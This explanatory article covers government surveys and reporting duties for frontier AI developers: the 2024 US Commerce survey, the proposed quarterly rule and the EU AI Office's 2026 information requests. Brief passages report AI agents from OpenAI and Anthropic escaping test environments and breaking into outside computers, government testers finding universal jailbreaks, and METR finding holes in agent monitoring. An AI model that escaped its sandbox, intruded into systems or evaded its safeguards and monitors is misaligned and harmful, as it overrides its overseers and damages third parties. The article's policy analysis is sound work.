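# Government surveys of frontier AI developers and compute providers

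## What governments ask AI developers and computing operators, and why

In a government survey of frontier AI developers and compute providers, officials send named companies questions about AI models and the computers used to build them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the most capable level. Compute providers, or cluster operators, own or run large groups of AI chips, for their own use or for rent. The United States sent out a compulsory survey in January 2024. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers under the EU's AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

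The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the 2024 survey, explained its reasons for asking in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment will want to build advanced models into their products, so officials need to know how many companies can supply such models, how reliably the models behave and how well their developers protect them from hackers. BIS also wanted to know about any dangerous abilities that developers had found, since an adversary might use the same models to develop weapons. These reasons mostly concern defence, partly because the legal authority for the survey comes from a defence statute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues more generally that responding well to new risks from AI requires current and reliable information about the systems that pose them.

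### Who holds the knowledge

A developer knows what it has trained, what it plans to train next, how its models performed in tests and which of them its staff already use. Outsiders can learn much about a model once it is on sale, because customers report faults, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders don't get this information about a model that stays inside the company. Regulators then learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

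A cluster operator knows how many chips it has, where they are, how much power they draw and who pays for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that operators already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. These records and data are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and to estimate how much computation the job has used. But an operator cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

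Several large AI firms run their own data centres, so the developer and the operator are sometimes the same company. In those cases, a government cannot use one set of answers as an independent check on the other.

Officials mainly see what companies publish, sell or must report. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Regulators in some other fields have much better access to information. Kwon and Casper mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives detailed trial protocols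 before a drug company begins testing.

### The terms in the questions

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS's proposed rule covered any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two. A cluster is a set of machines connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. BIS set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is what 100,000 chips deliver at 10¹⁵ each. A cluster running at that rate would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their peak, and at 40% of it the same job would take 29 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likens the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands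 of chips to that of a small city.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of them has the model, without needing the training data or the computing cluster used to train it. Fifty billion weights at two bytes each take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on many phones.

Red-team testing is an attempt to break a model's safeguards or make it show dangerous abilities. For example, a tester might pose as a novice who wants to grow a pathogen, then record how far the model's help would take such a person.

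Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. For example, Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, before outsiders had access. Researchers disagree about how to define the term. Kwon and Casper count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work in the lab, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can buy it too. If officials use the narrower definition in a questionnaire, a company can truthfully leave out a commercial model that also helps to build its successor.

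### Five ways to learn about a company

Governments get some of their information from voluntary disclosure and whistleblowers, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists both among the routes to "regulatory visibility". Officials also have five main methods of gathering information themselves, which vary greatly in cost.

A one-off survey puts the same questions to many companies at once and shows the industry at a single date. BIS estimates in its 2025 filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, that a company needs 8 to 14 hours to complete one of its ordinary surveys. Four government employees handle up to three assessments at a time, at a total of $576,876 a year in pay and overhead. BIS adds that verifying, storing and analysing the data also costs money, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The main drawback is delay. BIS typically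 takes 12 to 18 months from the formal request to a final report, and by then a frontier developer may well have replaced every model it described.

A standing reporting duty requires a company to report at fixed intervals, or after events such as serious incidents, without being asked. This lets officials follow changes over time, but it makes more work for companies. BIS estimated that the quarterly AI reports it proposed in the Federal Register would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and it expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. If all 15 did, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, some thirty times the effort of an ordinary survey. Reporting also creates a security risk, because a government file on every leading developer's plans and defences is worth stealing. The trade association CCIA (2024) asked BIS to specify how it would protect the information and to explicitly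 exempt that information from freedom-of-information requests.

In a request for information, a regulator demands particular documents or answers from a particular company. It can get much more detail this way than from a general questionnaire, and it pays for little beyond the staff who draft the request and read the response. But the regulator has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper raise this problem about the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025. The bill would let officials demand code, training data and even model weights, but they would first have to know which company to approach, and they would have no reason to approach a company about a system it used only internally.

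In a direct test, government specialists themselves work with the model or its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful use. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, since the companies needed outsiders to find them. But testing requires scarce experts and a lot of computing time. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. CAISI does more than test models, but that is still far more than four survey staff would cost.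 Testers also see only the models that a company gives them.

An audit or inspection takes outsiders into a company's records, premises or working systems. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's arrangements for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection of chips as highly effective but so labour-intensive that they would save it for high-risk cases. Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during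 the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running cheap remote checks all the time and visiting when something looks wrong. A survey could serve as the remote check on AI developers if the answers are good enough to show officials where to look.

### The industrial base survey

The US survey of AI companies grew out of the industrial base survey, a compulsory questionnaire that BIS sends to the companies in one industry to judge whether that industry can support the country's defence. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives BIS the power to send it. When BIS (2024) announced a survey on where American companies buy older kinds of computer chip, it said it had carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from shipbuilding to rocket propulsion. It sent out its questions on AI eight days later.

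Another agency, often within the Defense Department, usually requests the study. BIS drafts the questions, tests them on outside experts and a few companies, and sends the final form as a spreadsheet with drop-down menus and checkboxes. Companies answer on production, suppliers, employment, finances and research, typically for the past three years plus a forecast for the next. BIS also worked on its *Critical Facilities Survey* with the Defense Security Service, and the survey was mandatory for every location with a facility the service had cleared.

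The legal terms are fairly strict. Under BIS regulations, a company cannot refuse to answer by citing a non-disclosure agreement with a customer. If it does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is not. An authorised company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the company's knowledge. BIS can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony, although under its regulations it can simply send back an incomplete or inadequate form.

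BIS treats the answers as confidential and publishes only aggregate figures. That works well in a large industry, and BIS expects its surveys to go to about 28,000 companies a year. With 15 companies or fewer, an average may identify a particular firm, so the public will probably see very little of what frontier developers report.

### Four kinds of question

Officials repeatedly ask about four subjects, whichever method they use. The examples below come from the proposed US rule and, for internal use and stress tests, from questions that Charnock and colleagues drew up for developers.

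| Subject | Typical questions | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activities and plans | Which large models is the company training, and which will it start within six months? What work do its models do internally? | The developer |
| Hardware | Which large clusters does the company have, where are they, and how much computing power does each provide? | The operator |
| Capabilities and test results | What did red-team tests show about help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, or a model's ability to copy itself? | The developer, or outside testers with access |
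| Security and risk management | Who holds the model weights, and what protects them? Has anyone tried to defeat the safeguards? | The developer, and the operator for the data centre |

Answers about hardware are the easiest to check, because they are mostly locations and quantities that officials can compare with sales records or power bills. Test results are harder to check, because they depend on how hard the testers tried. Answers about security are harder still, because a company can describe its precautions accurately without knowing whether they would stop a capable thief.

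Commerce Department officials argued in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that compulsory surveys are a necessary first source of knowledge, and supporters add that they are inexpensive. Opponents regard them as overreach that forces private companies to disclose secrets and burdens them with paperwork. Others extend the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) and argue that the answers are worth little unless someone outside the company checks them.

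## The United States survey of 2024 and the quarterly reports proposed after it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave work to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters, under the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed in September to replace it with quarterly reports. It had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

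### What the order required

The duty to report on models applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), was trained on broad data and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also be very good, or easy to modify to become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities. Otherwise, a company could have exempted its most capable model by training it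 to refuse dangerous requests.

The companies had to tell the government about their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response.

Under the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on how to run such tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. But section 4.2 did not require anyone to run a test, so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no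 results to report on that subject.

The duty to report on clusters applied to more people but required less information. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Under this part of the order, they didn't have to report who used the cluster or for what. A separate provision dealt with cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on that in January 2024 but never finished that rule either.

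### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued the survey on Friday 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, and Raimondo announced it the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), she did not say when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information.

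The White House then announced in a fact sheet, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), that it was compelling developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. The results were therefore hard to compare, since two developers could both report on biological weapons after running quite different tests.

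Very little else about the survey is public. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), BIS said it had sent the survey to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". BIS therefore chose the recipients, and any developer it overlooked would not have received the survey. BIS did not mention companies that only own clusters and may not have surveyed them, although the order covered them. Press reports in January named OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the companies that the new requirement would affect, but BIS has not confirmed that any of them received the survey.

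The questions presumably followed the order's list, since BIS described the answers as responsive to section 4.2(a). BIS did not reproduce the questions in the notice. It referred readers to a government website for the forms used in its earlier surveys but did not say whether the AI form was there.

BIS never published:

- the names or number of the companies that received the survey
- how many of them answered, and how fully
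- any results, even as the aggregate figures it publishes for other industries
- any decision that it or another agency took because of the answers

Even specialist lawyers had trouble working out what the White House had announced in January 2024. In September, lawyers writing on the legal commentary site Mondaq concluded from BIS's new proposal that the announcement "now appears" to have meant a mandatory survey. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in a press release that month.

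It is also unclear how many finished models the survey could have covered. The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models. A Congressional Research Service report suggested that this was slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. Eight months after the survey, BIS wrote that the threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use". If BIS kept to the threshold in January, companies would have had to report mainly on models they were still training or planning, so there would have been few safety results to collect. BIS may have asked about smaller models too, but it hasn't said so.

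Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave a more confident account on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast in June 2024. He said the Defense Production Act made companies hand over "much more detailed safety testing information" than they had promised to publish, and do so before releasing their systems. He also said the government was using the Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", which goes further than the text of section 4.2.

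Buchanan expected the questions to improve after the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, published testing guidance due by the end of July. The government would then base its questions to companies on that guidance, which could have made the answers easier to compare. But BIS mentioned only the January survey in its September notice, so a second round had probably not gone out by then. When the podcast's host asked whether AI companies were telling him everything, Buchanan replied, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything," though he was speaking generally rather than about the survey answers.

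### From one survey to four reports a year

Biden's order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not supply. On 11 September 2024, BIS therefore proposed adding section 702.7 to its regulations on industrial base surveys, and gave the public until 11 October to comment. Companies that had completed the January survey would only have to report what had changed.

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation set up under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS defined "company" to include universities, research centres and non-profit groups. The rule would not have covered a developer incorporated in France and training its models there.

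A very large training run triggered the duty to report, as did acquiring or developing a very large cluster. BIS kept the order's main numbers but changed some details.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
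| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | In a single data centre | No such condition |
| Peak performance of the cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-site condition would have widened coverage, because an operator could no longer stay below the trigger just by spreading its machines over neighbouring buildings. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count as one cluster.

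BIS also told operators to calculate peak performance "without sparsity". Some AI chips can run faster by skipping certain zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers often advertise that higher speed, but operators would have used the lower figure.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one because a much smaller model might be dangerous if it specialises in biology. BIS gave no date for its planned separate survey of these models.

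The training trigger depended on computation alone. A company had to notify BIS of "any AI model training run" above the limit, even if it thought the model harmless. This is sensible, because nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. The definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered only later, when BIS sent its detailed questions.

BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. But it did not explain whether a developer should add the operations from the two stages together or count them as separate runs, which could determine whether a developer close to the limit had exceeded it.

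Companies would have reported in two stages. A company would first send BIS a short email identifying its large training runs and clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions on the order's three subjects: activities and plans, the model weights and their protection, and red-team results. It could also ask about other matters related to a model's safety and reliability, or to national security risks. Under the proposal, the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so companies could not have known in advance exactly what BIS would ask.

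Under the proposal, a plan to start a large training run within six months would also have been enough to require an AI company to report. By contrast, for at least one of its other surveys, BIS tells companies that it regards their forecasts as speculative and wants them only for aggregate statistics.

### How one company would have reported

Suppose BIS had put the rule into force at the start of 2025. In May, an invented American developer called Fernhill decides to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, starting on 8 September. Companies must send their notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April date has passed, so Fernhill does not send a notice yet.

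On 15 July Fernhill emails BIS to say that it plans a run above the threshold. The notice must cover everything planned up to 15 January 2026. BIS sends its questions on 22 July, although the rule sets no deadline for BIS. Fernhill then has 30 calendar days, until 21 August, to reply.

Fernhill can describe where it will train the model, who will have access to the machines and how it will store the weights. It has no red-team results, because the model doesn't exist yet. If Fernhill leaves a question blank, BIS can return the form and demand a complete one within 14 days, as many times as necessary. Fernhill's form is complete, but on 28 August BIS asks which contractors can enter the data centre. Fernhill has seven days to answer a request for clarification, so its reply is due on 4 September. It could also ask for more time.

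Training starts on 8 September as planned. Fernhill doesn't need permission, and the rule gives BIS no power to delay the run. On 15 October Fernhill reports that the run is under way. BIS sends more questions on 20 October, and Fernhill answers them by 19 November, a day before training ends. Fernhill then tests the model for three weeks and releases it on 15 December.

The next notice is due on 15 January 2026. If BIS sends its questions on 20 January, Fernhill has until 19 February to supply the test results. By then the public will have been using the model for more than nine weeks. BIS could perhaps get the results sooner by asking for clarification of the November answers, but only if it knew the tests were finished. Buchanan had said that the government would see safety results before release, but the quarterly timetable would not have guaranteed this because BIS had not tied any deadline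 to a model's release.

A drafting problem could have made the delay worse. BIS said in its explanation of the proposal that companies would report their activities in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. Egan, Simon and colleagues read the rule the same way in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden. But the draft's instructions for the notice mention only planned activities. If Fernhill had no further runs planned in January, it might have argued that it did not have to notify BIS. BIS could have fixed this with a few words in the final version.

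Suppose instead that Fernhill reports the finished run in January and then gives up training large models. It must still email BIS every quarter to confirm that it has nothing to report, starting on 15 April 2026 and ending with the seventh notice on 15 October 2027. It can then stop writing until it has another large run or cluster to report. If it plans a new run before the seventh notice, it must report that at the next quarterly date, and the count of seven starts again.

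Fernhill gave BIS almost eight weeks' notice of its run, partly because of when it decided to train. A company that decided on 16 July to start training on 1 October could have waited until 15 October to tell BIS, two weeks after the start. BIS asked for comments on whether quarterly notices were frequent enough. A simple improvement would have been to require a notice before the start of any large run, and another before release.

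### The reasons BIS gave

BIS's authority came from the Defense Production Act, so it had to connect each kind of question to national defence. It relied partly on the Act's broad definition of the term, which includes homeland security, space, and military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. BIS also pointed out that the Act links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support defence.

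Defence companies already used AI. One of BIS's examples was flights in which Shield AI's software piloted a Kratos Firejet, an unmanned jet. Once officials knew how many American companies could supply more advanced models, they could decide whether they needed to "stimulate development" of more models, or of particular types. This is a reason to encourage the industry and has little to do with restricting dangerous systems.

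An unpredictable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident. BIS wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested the models' reliability, so that officials could judge where the military could safely use them.

An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so BIS wanted details of companies' cybersecurity measures, staff and practices to work out which models were secure enough to go into defence products.

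**Dangerous abilities.** If red-team tests showed that a model could help foreign governments or terrorists develop weapons, officials might need to invest in countermeasures or make sure the developer had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

The last of these reasons is the closest to what the White House had told the public. In January Buchanan had told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". BIS's proposal set no such bar. It required companies to report regardless of how safe their models were, and a company that reported alarming test results would have complied fully. Officials would have needed some other legal power to act on what companies reported.

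Opponents disputed whether the Act allowed the government even to ask the survey questions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, challenged Raimondo on this at a House hearing in June 2024, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

### How many companies, and how much work

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report. It was quite possible that no company would qualify on the basis of its models, since hardly any model in use had taken 10²⁶ operations to train. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though it could hold the number down by raising the thresholds, which the order required the Commerce Department to update regularly.

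BIS certified that the rule would not seriously affect small businesses because it considered all the companies concerned to be large and well resourced. It did not explain how it had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year, or say how much of that time was for the short notices and how much for the detailed answers. The notices would probably have taken very little time. Most of the work would have gone into the answers, whose length depended on questions BIS had not yet written.

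American agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they ask many companies the same questions. BIS planned to use the approval it already had for its industrial base surveys, and it believed the extra 5,000 hours were too few to require changing the overall estimate. Using the existing approval would have let BIS start quickly once the rule was final.

The same confidentiality law would have applied to the quarterly reports. BIS may not publish a company's answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence, but it can use them inside the government. Egan and colleagues thought the reports could inform future export controls on the models themselves, so a company's answers might have helped officials restrict foreign sales of its own best model. At that time, models faced far fewer export restrictions than the chips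 used to train them.

### Revocation and what survived it

Egan and colleagues expected BIS to put the rule into effect quickly. It had not done so by December 2024, when Buchanan spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Trump campaign had already promised to revoke the order. The interviewer asked Buchanan which parts of the order absolutely had to continue (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He talked about building infrastructure in America, keeping systems safe, hiring technical staff, using AI for national security and staying ahead of China. He did not mention the reporting requirement, although it was the order's main demand on AI developers.

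Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other policies. He also froze unfinished federal regulations until his own officials had reviewed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* concluded that the freeze had paused the BIS proposal, and that the proposal was unlikely to survive unchanged because Republicans objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. In another order that week, on AI, Trump told his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke anything that did not support American dominance in AI.

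BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposed rule, though this is hard to confirm. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). But AGORA collected the text in November 2024, before Trump took office, and warns that it may be out of date. Whether BIS has withdrawn the rule makes little difference to companies, because a proposed rule imposes no duties and the order that called for this one has been revoked.

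No public document shows whether BIS still has the survey answers, whether it passed them to other agencies or whether anyone used them to make a decision. BIS followed the pilot survey with a proposal for regular reports, but it did not describe any lesson from the answers, even in general terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials learned anything from the survey that they could not have read in the companies' own publications.

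BIS can probably still send AI companies a new survey. Its power to survey industries comes from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order, and Trump did not remove either when he revoked Biden's order. So far his administration has preferred cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI expands voluntary national security oversight of the most capable models but does not require a licence or clearance in advance.

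## Reporting duties and information requests in force in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to fine AI developers that refuse to answer its questions or answer them falsely. California requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office. The US federal government, which ran a compulsory survey in January 2024, now relies mostly on companies to volunteer information.

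### Who must answer in the European Union

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models capable of many different tasks and offer them in the EU. The Act applies wherever a provider has its headquarters, so OpenAI has the same duties as Mistral, a French developer. By contrast, whether the 2024 BIS proposal covered a company depended mainly on where the company was based.

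Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An annex to the AI Act requires the documentation to include the number of parameters and the compute, time and energy used in training. The documentation therefore covers much of what an industry survey would collect about a finished model. Providers must keep it up to date anyway, so sending it to the regulator should take little extra work.

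Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Fernhill, the invented developer in the earlier example, decided in May on a training run twenty times the European threshold and told BIS about it on 15 July. If Fernhill meant to sell the model in Europe, it would probably have had to tell the Commission by mid-June.

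These providers must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that companies can sign. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards by about the time they release it. That is earlier than the BIS timetable would have required.

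The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code. A company that hasn't signed still has duties under the Act, but must show in another way that it meets them.

The Act has no equivalent of the American reports on clusters. A company that only rents out AI chips doesn't provide a model, so the Commission cannot use the Act's information requests to ask how many chips the company has or who uses them. The Commission can ask a model's developer how much computing power went into training, but it has no report from the cluster operator to compare with the answer.

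### How a request under Article 91 works

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which holds the formal power to send requests. *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation described above, or for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The questions can be very detailed but must concern compliance, so the Commission could hardly use Article 91 to count potential military suppliers, as BIS wanted to do.

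The Commission can also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its own work.

The Commission usually starts by talking with developers. It has held these "technical compliance dialogues" since 2025 and calls them a first tool of choice. It keeps its formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough.

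Each formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline, whereas BIS proposed a standard 30 days. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The fines are far larger than those for refusing a BIS survey. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for a misleading answer. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The Commission can fine companies only for intentional or negligent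 conduct, so a careful company should not be fined for an honest mistake.

The consequences of not replying are less clear. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine and does not mention a second warning. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would first send a new request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information", which suggests that it is following the EU's practice in other fields. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company can be fined for a false answer to a "simple request", but it can be fined for not replying only if the Commission requested the information by formal decision.

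The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission adopted it less than two weeks before its powers began. The Commission can send requests without opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The company can then see the evidence, although its outside lawyers and experts may see some documents that its own staff may not. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

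The Commission can go further if a company's answers are inadequate. Article 92 of the Act lets it demand access to the model itself, either to check compliance when an information request has not produced enough or to investigate systemic risks. Under the 2026 regulation, this access can extend to:

- the model weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

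The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators try. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other providers over at least the previous 12 months.

A company also has a reason to answer truthfully even if officials are unlikely to notice a falsehood at once, because the Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

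In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The BIS proposal included no such power.

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, such as the rules for "high-risk" uses, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. It presents staffing as a bigger concern, citing a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office needs far more people than BIS's small survey team because it has to decide whether each company is obeying the law.

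### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have worked out which rules apply to them, drafted their documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

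Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that week that the office's questions on safety and security asked how developers protect their models and buildings, and in particular how they would stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. The office also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions are close to the ones BIS planned to ask about model weights and red-team tests. BIS also wanted to know about future training runs, which Virkkunen did not mention.

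The other questions were about copyright and transparency. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The office therefore used these questions mainly to pursue companies it already suspected of not meeting their obligations.

Press accounts differ on how many companies received a request, and the Commission has not published a list. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Star, cited a total of more than 30, which the Commission gave on 1 September. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gave the same figure a few days earlier and said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gave "more than 30" as the number asked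 about copyright alone. Mätzler's account may explain the difference. He says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the office probably sent the basic questions to all 30 or so companies and the security questions to a smaller group of undisclosed size.

The Commission has also not made the deadline for replies public.

It is unclear whether the leading developers received requests. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had, but said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a similar account. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, and by mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received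 one.

This is a sensible use of a small staff, since the office learns most by writing to the companies it knows least about. But it gives up one of the main advantages of a survey, that every company answers the same questions. If the AI Office learns about Anthropic's security in meetings and about a smaller rival's in a formal letter, it may find the two hard to compare. A company also faces a fine for a misleading answer to a formal request, but less clearly for a misleading remark in a meeting.

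### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that summer. In a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before these became public. This contradicts the complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a blog post. The officials expected more information from the companies and left open whether they would need to follow up formally.

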